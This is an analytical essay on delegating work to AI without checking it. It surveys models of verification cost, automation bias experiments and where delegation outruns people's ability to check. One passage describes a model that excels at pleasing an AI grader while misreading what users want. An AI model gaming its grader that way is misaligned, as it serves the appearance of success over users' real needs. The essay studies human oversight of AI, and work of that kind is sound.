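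But the model didn't have to choose the problem, and every attempt ended in a score. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research judgement, and TasteVal leaves that part out. On TASTE, which comes closer to testing it, models did little better than guessing. An AI could therefore be better than experts at improving a score and still be bad at deciding which score matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes something similar in everyday use in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would like, but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

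How quickly AI is improving at this kind of judgement also depends on the measure. The leading models' advantage on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the amount of computing saved, but performance measured by final scores has doubled about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration.

Neither side can easily produce evidence that the other should accept. Researchers need some way to score open-ended work to show that AI is good at it, but a sceptic can then reply that the task was checkable after all. Claims that AI is bad at such work usually rely on expert opinion, and the experts in TASTE agreed only after discussion and heavy filtering. The evidence so far supports some carry-over from checkable tasks to judgements made while pursuing a clear goal, but very little to choosing the goal.

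### Plans that take decades

Carry-over matters most for long-range strategy, where people have little other evidence to judge the AI's advice by. Suppose Ruth's town council asks an AI whether to build a flood wall or move the houses nearest the river. Residents disagree about how much the old streets are worth. The flood that would test the decision may not come for forty years. Since the town can choose only one plan, it will never learn how the other would have turned out.

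The council would need a very long time to judge the AI by its record. Suppose a good adviser's plans succeed 60% of the time and a poor adviser's 40%, and the council initially thinks its adviser is equally likely to be either. One success raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to only 60%. If the adviser is good, the council would need about 40 decisions on average to be 95% sure of it, or about 200 years at one major decision every five years.

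An AI that advised hundreds of towns at once would build a track record faster, but the towns would have to agree on what counts as success and would still have to wait for the floods. By then, its developer would have replaced the model many times. Testing the AI on past decisions is quicker, although its training data may include their outcomes.

The council can still check parts of the plan. An engineer can check the cost of the wall, and the AI can predict how many households will accept an offer to move by next spring. If the prediction is badly wrong, the council has a good reason to doubt the rest of the plan. A correct prediction is weaker evidence in the AI's favour, because the AI could be right about next spring and still have misjudged the next forty years.

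## Why would a sensible person delegate without checking?

A town council has good reason to pay an engineer to check the cost of a flood wall, because a mistake could cost it millions. Hardly anyone would pay a chef to check a recipe. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose Ruth's agent books the wrong date or airport on one flight in 50, and each mistake would cost her £200. Reading the confirmation takes a minute and catches every mistake, so checking saves her £4 a flight on average and is well worth her time. With a better agent that makes a mistake on one flight in 5,000, checking saves her only 4p a flight. She could then sensibly stop checking, and a later mistake would not make that decision unreasonable.

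Ruth can catch very few mistakes in the Hungarian letter herself, so she would have to pay a translator, say £40, to check it. If one letter in ten contained a mistake that did £50 of harm, even a perfect check would save only £5 on average. Most of that harm would fall on her cousin, so if Ruth counted only her own losses, she would have almost no reason to check.

The case for checking is also weaker when the possible loss is far off. Ruth could lose £27,000 to a fund's higher fees, but that loss is thirty years away, and if her money can earn 5% a year, it is equivalent to losing about £6,200 today. If there were a one in ten chance that her plan had this fault, and an adviser would spot it four times in five, his check would be worth about £500 to her. She might reasonably refuse to pay him £1,000 for it, although she could compare the fees herself for free.

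Ruth also needs an error rate to apply the rule. She can estimate one for the booking agent but not for the translations, because she can't see the mistakes in them.

### When somebody else bears the loss

At work, an employee usually does the checking, while the employer bears most of the harm from mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically. A worker decides whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. The last column below gives the values for a worked example. These are the paper's defaults, except for the cost of working by hand, which the paper varies and the example fixes at 2.5.

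| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability that the worker gives the task to the AI | She chooses |
| s | Effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1 | She chooses |
| α | Her ability at checking | Varies |
| φ(s) | Chance that she detects an AI error with effort s | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| p_w, p_a | Chance that the worker or the AI gets the task right | 0.75, 0.65 |
| C_w, C_a | Cost of doing the task by hand or with the AI | 2.5, 0 |
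| C_v(s) | Cost of checking with effort s | s |
| b_W, ℓ_W | Worker's gain from success and loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | Employer's gain from success and loss from failure | 14, 12 |
| ξ | Share of the worker's costs that the employer bears | 0.3 |

The chance that the task ends up right is

p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The first term covers tasks that the worker does correctly by hand, and the second covers tasks that the AI gets right. The third covers AI errors that she detects and then puts right. The cost of all this is

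cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

Each side's utility, a score for how well things turn out for it, is then

worker's utility = b_W·p − ℓ_W(1 − p) − cost

employer's utility = b_I·p − ℓ_I(1 − p) − ξ·cost

The worker chooses d and s to maximize her own utility. The employer sees the outcome but doesn't control how she works. If she does the task by hand, her utility is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the employer's is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. The same calculations for the other options give the following.

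| | Chance the task is right | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| AI, checked by a worker with ability 1 | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

A worker with ability 1 does best by checking with an effort of about 0.68, which detects 58% of the AI's errors. She and her employer both gain from using the AI. A worker who is bad at checking also gains, because she avoids the task's cost of 2.5, but her employer loses.

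She doesn't check because checking would cost her more than she expects to gain from it. Detecting an AI error is worth 8 to her, because redoing the task costs 2.5 and has a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, which is worth 14 more to her. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so detecting every error would be worth 2.8 per task. Her first bit of effort detects errors at a rate of 2α per unit of cost, where α is her ability, so it is worthwhile only if 2α × 2.8 is more than 1, which requires an ability above about 0.18. Once she uses the AI, her employer would want her to check at any ability above about 0.02, because it has more at stake and bears less than a third of the cost.

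Once her ability passes 0.18, she starts to check, and her effort rises quickly, to 0.15 at an ability of 0.2 and 0.49 at 0.3. But her employer does better than when she worked by hand only once her ability reaches about 0.37. At 0.3, she checks every task she delegates, and her employer would still be better off if she had never had the AI.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

In this model, a worker delegates either all of her tasks or none, because each additional task she gives the AI changes her utility by the same amount. Suppose she is a poor checker. If doing a task by hand lowers her utility by slightly less than 1.4, she does every task by hand, though she is almost indifferent. If it lowers her utility by slightly more than that, perhaps because she is a bit more tired, she gives every task to the AI and checks none of them. Her own utility hardly changes, but her employer's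 falls from about 7.1 to 4.9.

A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose a worker is poor at checking the AI's work, and doing the task by hand takes her 1.2 units of effort. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she still prefers to do the task herself, and her employer's utility is 7.14. If the AI improves to 70%, she switches to it without checking, though it is still less accurate than she is, and her employer's utility falls to 6.2.

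Huang and colleagues chose their numbers to make these effects visible, so the sizes of the effects don't measure how much real employers lose. The sudden shift in delegation also depends on the model's assumptions. When the researchers made each further bit of delegation more burdensome for the worker, she went through a stage of delegating some tasks and not others. The model also leaves out learning, and its workers never mistakenly change a correct answer, as real people sometimes do.

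To show how the model could be used with real data, the researchers applied it to one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The researchers inferred that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. But there were only 38 cases, so the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single X-ray. They had also dropped cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI. They describe the exercise as an illustration, and it isn't evidence that clinicians behave as the model predicts.

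### Work that is cheap to do and expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Besides the cost of verifying a task, described earlier, they define

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private data that firms hold. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. A firm gives a task to an agent once this cost falls below the wage of a person who could do it. Someone checks the result only if the check costs less than a budget, B, which is the most that anyone is willing to pay for it.

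These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The zone names below are the researchers' own, and the numbers describe an invented economy with 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 35 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 25 tasks |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 15 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 25 tasks |

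The "Measurability Gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Here it is 60% − 50%, or 10 percentage points. This understates the share of tasks at risk, which is 25%, because the subtraction also takes off the 15% of tasks that people can check but agents can't yet do cheaply. The gap could be zero while agents did a lot of unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure. It becomes more accurate as agents take over more tasks and the bottom row empties.

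They argue that the gap will widen because computing power keeps growing and human experience doesn't grow with it. This is plausible, but much of it follows from how they defined the two costs, since computing power appears only in the cost of automating. They consider having AI check AI, which would lower the cost of checking too, but they assume the checker would share the blind spots of the system it checks. They also take wages, the budget for checking and the growth of computing power as given. Nobody has measured how many real tasks fall into each zone.

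### How unchecked work can pay

A firm may know that a task belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone and still use an agent for it. Suppose an agent saves the firm £30 a job compared with a careful employee, and checking the agent's work would cost £40 a job. One job in 100 goes wrong and does £6,000 of damage, an average of £60 a job. Customers and strangers bear nine-tenths of that damage, so the firm loses an average of £6 a job against the £30 it saves.

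The firm loses £10 a job if it checks every job and makes £24 a job if it checks none, but without checking everyone else loses £54 a job. If the firm had to pay for all of the damage, it would lose £30 a job without checking and would go back to using the employee. So the firm doesn't have to be reckless or confused about the risk to delegate without checking, as long as somebody else pays for most of the damage.

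Competition also pushes firms to delegate without checking. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, describes companies that generate more code than anyone can review line by line and often ship it anyway. A firm that waited for someone to read its code would release its product later than a rival that didn't.

Catalini and colleagues summarise the resulting harm as

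harm = (1 − τ)(1 − v) × L

where L is the amount of work that agents do, v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow what people want, from 0 to 1. They call this a "Trojan Horse" effect because the bad work looks like good work until later.

Their model is too pessimistic about unchecked work because it counts only verified work as economic output, so a correct translation that nobody checked adds nothing. But such a translation is still useful if it tells Ruth's cousin the right time to meet her train. Huang and colleagues' model seems more realistic here, since unchecked AI work is worth 4.9 to the employer, which is less than the alternatives but well above zero. On the other hand, the formula gives no harm when τ is 1, although an AI trying to do exactly what Ruth wants can still get a Hungarian verb wrong.

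### Where the next checkers come from

People who are good at checking work have usually spent years doing it. If firms give the junior work to AI, they may have fewer experienced people to check AI's work later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, the long-run stock of experience is

experience = (time spent on practical work + time spent on simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades

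If AI takes over half of the practical work and no training replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves. Less experienced checkers take longer, so each check then takes twice as long and, if wages stay the same, costs twice as much. Some checks would become unaffordable. No individual firm has much reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains at its own expense can take her experience to a competitor.

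The checkers who remain also help automate their own work. When a senior lawyer corrects an AI's contract, her correction can become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse".

As early evidence for the missing junior loop, they cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment was stable or growing in those where it mostly helps people do their work. This fits the first step of the argument, but it will take years to find out whether there are fewer good checkers as a result.

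The equation also leaves out time spent checking, so in the model a junior who spends all day looking for an AI's mistakes gains no experience. That seems wrong, since people learn from finding mistakes. She may learn less than she would by doing the work herself, but the model assumes the amount is zero instead of estimating it.

### When people skip checks that would have paid

The explanations so far assume that people correctly weigh the pros and cons of checking. Psychologists also attribute unchecked work to an error in judgment called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

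*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can make people follow bad advice and miss problems that the system didn't mention. For example, Ruth might choose an expensive fund because the AI recommended it, or fail to notice that the AI left out her employer's pension contributions.

One explanation is that attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covering aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot else to think about. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), some studies found that people relied more on automated advice when they were short of time, and others found that they relied on it less.

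In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to test how readily people adopt wrong answers, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents, which anyone can confirm by adding up the prices.

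Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. Compared with working without AI, people in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. So some people gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right by themselves. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

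Surrendering may still have been a good bet. If people always gained 25 points when the chatbot was right and lost 15 when it was wrong, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. An ordinary chatbot is right far more often than that on short puzzles. The participants could have scored even higher by checking, but a better score may not have been worth the effort to them.

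Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people who had fluent help from AI felt they understood a lot but learned the least. It used to be fairly sensible to trust good writing, since a person who can explain planning law clearly has probably studied it, but a chatbot writes just as clearly when it is wrong.

People also avoid effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong figures, even though looking for errors took the same effort in both groups.

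Participants' attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted their performance better than anything else. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who liked automation accepted too many wrong figures.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Avoiding effort can be rational. In Huang and colleagues' model, a sensible worker takes effort into account, so a worker who has to correct every error she reports has a good reason to report fewer. Other observations are more useful for telling a bias from a reasonable choice.

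If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, they should check more when being right is worth more to them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which people without a bonus accepted an AI's suggestion without trying the problem themselves 50.5% of the time. One bonus scheme reduced this to 13.0% and another to 19.9%. A fixed habit of trusting machines would not have produced such large drops. Both schemes made people rely less on the AI even on problems where it was better than they were. On those problems, reliance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% under the first scheme, which rewarded effort indiscriminately, and to 52.3% under the second. The second scheme did make people more selective, since their reliance fell by 21 percentage points on these problems and by 31 points overall.

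Two other experiments found weaker effects from incentives. Beck and colleagues found that bonuses made no consistent difference. When Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them how they had done, wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered people's accuracy. Both results are some evidence against the idea that people were simply weighing the effort of checking against the reward, although a small bonus may not have been worth that effort.

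Participants in experiments on automation bias often have little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the nine that did used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, and who earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks. Much of the apparent automation bias in the laboratory may therefore be people putting as much effort into a dull task as they think it deserves.

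Sensible people should also check more when an error is more likely. Most people in Yazan and colleagues' study looked up either every answer or none. They may have done so out of habit, or because they couldn't tell which answers were doubtful. A better experiment would state the AI's accuracy on each type of question, keep the effort of checking the same, and see whether people check more on the types where the AI makes more errors.

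Telling people the AI's accuracy would also show whether they had been reasoning sensibly from a wrong number. Huang and colleagues modelled a worker who believes that the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. The poor checker whose task costs 1.2 by hand would then delegate it, and her employer's utility would fall from 7.14 to 4.9. Her reasoning is sound, and the correct figure would be enough to change her mind. The people in Beck and colleagues' study who liked AI may also have thought it was more accurate than it was. If they kept accepting wrong figures after learning its true accuracy, that mistaken belief could no longer be the reason.

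The clearest sign of a bias may be how confident people are afterwards. A worker who sensibly skips checking an AI that is right 65% of the time should be about 65% confident in its answers. Shaw and Nave found that using the chatbot made people more confident even when it had led them to a wrong answer. That alone isn't a mistake, because someone who hasn't checked can't know which answers are wrong and should be equally confident in all of them. It would be a mistake if their average confidence were higher than the share of answers they got right.

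## Where is delegation likely to outrun checking?

Unchecked AI work does the most harm in tasks that people delegate heavily but have little ability to check. To find those tasks, researchers could ask people how much of each task they would delegate, then measure how well the same people could check the result. No published study seems to have done both for a wide range of tasks, though several cover part of the question.

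### Studies that come close

The closest evidence comes from a study of 13 Pakistani teachers, in which Farooq and colleagues matched each task to the standard teachers used to check it. More teachers accepted AI drafts or further help when there was a written standard, such as a textbook or answer key. Nine did so for lesson plans, nine for writing quizzes, seven for presentations and six for marking quizzes. When teachers could rely only on their own knowledge of the pupil, four accepted drafts of report-card comments, three accepted drafts of messages to parents, and two accepted help with encouragement.

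This looks like a link between willingness to delegate and checkability. However, the two measurements aren't independent, because the researchers based the standards on what the same teachers told them. They also couldn't tell what six of the teachers thought about report cards.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cover far more tasks, but they measure only checking, not delegation. Language models scored the 10,045 job tasks in their index that need no physical work. The average was 5.2 out of 10 for how easily someone could verify the result, and 6.6 for whether the task leaves a concrete product to inspect. So a lot of work produces something people can inspect but can't easily verify.

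Their tasks and the tasks that Shao and colleagues asked workers about both come from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. A researcher could match the two sets and see whether workers are more eager to delegate the tasks that are easier to verify. The study would be cheap and useful, but the index measures what a company training an AI could check, and workers may be able to check less.

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used language models to judge how much of each O\*NET task an AI agent could do as of October 2026. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2% of working time was at least partly delegable, and 2.5% was fully delegable. About 93% of the delegable time was therefore only partly delegable, meaning that a person would still have to do an essential step, or review and correct the work. The index doesn't separate these two cases or measure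 whether anyone could do the review well.

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) reports another survey, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 tasks they had done with AI. They reported more critical thinking when they were confident that they could evaluate the output, and less when they were confident in the AI. If these reports are accurate, people scrutinise AI least when they trust it and doubt their own ability to judge its work. But the survey left out tasks that people had refused to give to AI, and people who feel able to evaluate an answer may not be able to.

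One recent experiment comes close to testing whether people are more willing to delegate when they have a way to check the work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 engineering students seven short videos, each with a question and an answer presented as an AI's. Half the students also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions behind the answer. After each video, students said how they would handle a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and check its work 58.7% of the time, refuse its help 29.1%, and delegate fully 12.2%.

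Students who saw the diagram were much more inclined to delegate, even after the researchers adjusted for students' trust in the AI. The groups were small and uneven, so the estimated size of the effect is unreliable, and Chiatti and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Every student could check the answer by rewatching the video, so the diagram may have made the answer feel easier to check without making much difference to whether students could check it.

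### A rough comparison of nine areas

Without a proper study, one can at least compare the willingness scores from Wheeler and colleagues with a rough rating of how well users can check AI's work in each area. The ratings are illustrative judgements made for this comparison, not survey results. An area gets 3 if users can usually tell for themselves, and soon, whether the result is good, 2 if this is true of only some tasks, and 1 if users usually have to ask an expert, wait a long time or rely on a standard that people don't agree on.

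Travel, household tasks and creative work get 3, because a traveller can read a booking, a cook can taste the dinner, and people know whether they like a story. Communication and work get 2 because each includes both tasks that are easy to check, such as appointments and expense claims, and tasks that are harder to check, such as translations and judging job applicants. Learning, finance, medicine and mental health get 1.

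The next step is to rank the areas on both measures. Areas with the same rating each get the average of the places they fill. The three areas rated 3 fill places 1 to 3, so each gets rank 2.

| Area | Willingness rank | Checking rating | Checking rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Communication | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Learning | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 20.25 |
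| Household | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Personal finance | 5 | 1 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Work | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Medicine | 7 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Creative work | 8 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Mental health | 9 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| **Total** | | | | **78.5** |

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With tied ranks, the formula is

rank correlation = (A + B − D) / (2 × √(A × B))

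where D is the total in the last column, and A and B measure how spread out each set of ranks is (the sum of squared distances from the average rank, which is 5). Here A is 60 and B is 52.5, so the correlation is 34 / 112.2, or about 0.30.

The result depends heavily on the rating for creative work. People often disagree about whether a story or game is good, which would justify a rating of 1. With only that change, B becomes 49, D falls to 40, and the correlation rises to 69 / 108.4, or about 0.64.

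Nine areas are too few to support either correlation. Shuffling them at random would give 0.30 or more about one time in five, and 0.64 is still below the roughly 0.70 needed for statistical significance. Small errors in the survey could also change the first correlation. If the average for creative work had been 0.04 points higher, well within the survey's margin of error, it would have ranked above work and medicine, and the correlation would have been about 0.45 instead of 0.30.

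The individual rows are more useful than the total because creative work and learning account for 56 of the 78.5 points, in opposite directions. People are fairly reluctant to hand over creative work, even though they could judge it, and they are fairly willing to hand over learning without being able to judge the results.

### What people use and what they check

The next table adds what people are known to do, since stated willingness is only part of delegation. Most of the figures on use and checking come from the Pew, KFF, Gallup and OpenAI data described earlier. Pew's figure for making images and videos comes from *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). The figures cover different groups and periods, so comparing them down a column would be misleading.

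| Area | Willingness (0 to 4) | Known use | Who can check, and how soon | Observed checking | Likely mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | No good figure | The traveller, before paying | No good figure | Little |
| Communication | 2.37 | Writing and translation make up 21% of personal ChatGPT messages | The user for an appointment; a bilingual reader for a translation | No good figure | Translation outruns checking |
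| Learning | 2.26 | Part of the 28% of personal ChatGPT messages seeking practical guidance | A teacher, or the learner in a test with an answer key | In a small study, students clicked at most 12% of references | Delegation outruns checking |
| Household | 2.09 | No good figure | The user, often the same day | No good figure | Little |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | About 20% of people who sought financial advice | An adviser now; results can take decades | No good figure | Advice outruns checking |
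| Work | 1.96 | 38% of employed adults | The worker or a colleague, at very different speeds | Users check facts less often when Claude produces a finished item | Long jobs outrun checking |
| Medicine | 1.95 | 29% of adults in a year | A doctor, within days or after years | 58% of users followed up with a professional | Use outruns checking for people without a doctor |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 24% of adults make or edit images or videos | The user, at once, if only her taste matters | No good figure | People keep work they could check |
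| Mental health | 1.51 | 16% of adults in a year | A therapist, over weeks; nobody for a single reply | 42% of users followed up with a professional | Use outruns checking |

The table has gaps where nobody seems to have measured how often people check AI's financial advice or translations in everyday life. This is a problem because these are two of the areas where errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

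### Learning and translation

Of the nine areas, learning has the clearest mismatch between people's willingness to delegate to AI and their ability to check its work. A learner is often the person least able to notice a wrong explanation, yet respondents to the survey by Wheeler and colleagues trusted AI most with learning (3.33 out of 5), just ahead of travel (3.32). Only 9.7% wanted AI to do none of a learning task, the lowest share for any area.

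People may trust AI with work they can't check because they believe it knows the subject, and it often does. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who thought an AI was more likely to be right were much more likely to let it decide. Someone can believe an AI is likely to be right about Hungarian grammar without knowing enough Hungarian to correct its sentences.

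Delegating a learning task can cause trouble later even when the answer is easy to check. A student can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, so she might sensibly let an AI solve it. But *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which examines university mathematics, points out that the tasks students can most easily delegate may also build the skill they need to verify later work. If she delegates all her algebra this year, she may be unable to judge an AI's physics next year, even if she checked every algebra answer correctly.

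The problem may be smaller than it looks. The learning scenarios included debugging code, which people can test by running it. Respondents also thought that learning needed more collaboration than most areas did, so many probably wanted AI to tutor them rather than do the work for them. A teacher will usually correct a pupil's mistakes eventually, so the greater risk is to adults who teach themselves from a chatbot and may never be corrected.

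Translation has the same problem, but without a teacher or an exam to reveal mistakes. In the survey, similar shares asked the AI to do the task itself for translation (70%) and for scheduling (77%), which belongs to the same area but can be checked in a calendar. With so few answers per task, the gap could easily be chance. If checkability mattered much to people, they should be far more willing to let AI schedule appointments than translate.

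The mismatch between delegation and checking matters most for documents such as tenancy agreements, where one wrong number can be costly and is easy to miss because the sentence around it reads well.

### Money and emotional support

People are cautious about letting AI act on their money. In the FCA's survey, they were more willing to use it for saving and investing than for moving money between their own accounts, even though a poor choice of fund is much harder to notice than a wrong transfer.

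Delegation is therefore likely to outrun checking in investment advice, though the evidence is indirect. Most people who want financial advice do some research online, so many who ask an AI about money may also compare its answer with other sources. But that research may not tell them whether a plan suits them, which is what they are most likely to need advice about.

Unlike learning and money, emotional support is something people say they don't want to delegate. Respondents trusted AI less with mental health than with any other area (2.49 out of 5), and 44% would pay nothing to have such a task automated once. But people who won't pay can still use free chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, young adults are about twice as likely as adults in general to use chatbots this way.

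People are on average unwilling to use AI for emotional support, but a minority rely on it quite heavily, often without seeing a professional afterwards, so it would be a mistake to treat low average willingness as a reason not to worry. Some of them don't need a professional. Someone who complains about her day for ten minutes has nothing to verify, and she knows whether she feels better. Delegation outruns checking when she also asks, in the same conversation and the same tone, whether her sister is manipulating her or whether to stop taking her tablets.

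### Software and long jobs

Delegation can outrun checking even where the checks are excellent, as in software. Easy checking helps AI improve, so people delegate more, and the volume then becomes too much for the people who do the checks that still need a person. Computing and mathematics score highest among the main occupational groups in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how well AI could learn their tasks. Automated tests can keep up with more code, but maintainers still have to decide what belongs in their projects, and the backlog of security fixes suggests that they can't keep up.

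Long jobs done by agents may become a bigger problem, because longer jobs leave more to inspect. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort using E, the size of a task, and c, the effort of reviewing each unit of it. For routine work that a computer can check, human effort stays roughly constant as E grows. For routine work that a person must review, human effort is c × E. For work that is both new and hard to check, effort is (n + c) × E, where n is the share of the work that is new and needs a person to specify what they want.

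Suppose reviewing takes a quarter as long as doing the work. An agent's one-hour job then needs fifteen minutes of review, which most people could manage, but a forty-hour job needs ten hours. A manager with ten agents on forty-hour jobs would need a hundred hours to review them all, and would presumably read the agents' summaries instead of checking the work.

Checking a sample doesn't solve this if a single mistake can spoil the result. If Ruth's agent takes 200 steps overnight to switch her insurance, energy and phone contracts, and gets two of them wrong, checking 20 steps at random gives her only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Errors can also spread. If the agent misreads her income at the start, the later steps may all be consistent with one another and with the wrong figure.

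The length of a job also changes how people behave. In Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026), users who kept refining their work with Claude were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't, and four times as likely to point out missing context. This may be because careful people are more likely both to refine their work and to check Claude's. Still, when an agent works alone overnight, its user has few chances to ask why it did something.

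Comfort with delegating doesn't seem to be a sign of good judgement about when to do it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who felt more comfortable delegating at the start were much more confident in their output at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but their output was no more complete or valid.

There is little direct evidence about long jobs. Catalini and colleagues predict from theory that these jobs will come to cost almost nothing to automate but remain infeasible to verify. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's model raters judged full delegation to be most common for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes, which suggests that longer tasks more often need human work or review.

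Long jobs are a concern when they end in a report, a plan or a set of decisions and no test covers the whole result. Length alone doesn't make work uncheckable, since the proof assistant Lean can check even an enormous proof.

### Work that people keep although they could check it

Creative work is the main example among the nine areas, at least when someone is writing or drawing for herself. Ruth could ask an AI for six birthday poems for her mother and pick one in two minutes. Writing one herself would take an evening, though her mother might prefer it. That lost time matters more to someone who dislikes writing, has to produce a newsletter every week and could recognise a good one immediately.

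The time spent marking quizzes is easier to estimate. A teacher with 60 pupils who spends two minutes on each quiz needs two hours a week to mark them, or 72 hours a year for 36 weekly quizzes. If an AI marked them against the answer key and the teacher checked one in ten, she would spend about seven hours a year.

The government-school teachers who refused AI marking expected pupils to see it as a lack of effort, but they may be overestimating that reaction. The one student in Farooq and colleagues' study accepted AI-worded feedback if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, and objected to feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading. One student is too little evidence to be sure, and teachers also learn from marking what their class has misunderstood. But if pupils care mainly about whether the teacher looked at their work, she could tell them what she checked and still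 save most of the 65 hours. She could spend some of that time checking AI-written lesson material, which needs her expertise more than an answer key does.

People's reluctance to let AI move money between their accounts is a less convincing example of excessive caution. They can confirm a transfer in seconds, but they can't always reverse a mistaken one. Making the transfers themselves takes only a few minutes a month and avoids a small chance of a serious problem.

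People can also want to delegate checkable work but not delegate it. In Shao and colleagues' survey, the occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for very little use of Claude. Some of those workers may lack permission or suitable software, or may not know that an AI could do the task. Unlike the teachers, they don't object to delegating, so the time they lose should be easier to recover.

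Respondents in Wheeler and colleagues' survey said they would pay a median of $10 to have a creative task automated once, which suggests that most people lose little by doing one such task themselves. But these are rough guesses about imaginary services, and the loss would add up if the task came up every week.

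## Can the capacity to check be expanded?

A teacher who stops marking every quiz by hand frees some hours for checking, but time saved this way won't be enough to check all the work people now give to AI. Larger gains would have to come from making checks easier for users, having AI do some of the checking, testing systems instead of single answers, or holding someone responsible for mistakes. If these aren't enough, people could delegate less until better checks exist.

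### Helping users check

Links to sources make people somewhat more selective about which AI answers they accept. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 US adults answered hard factual questions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

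| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

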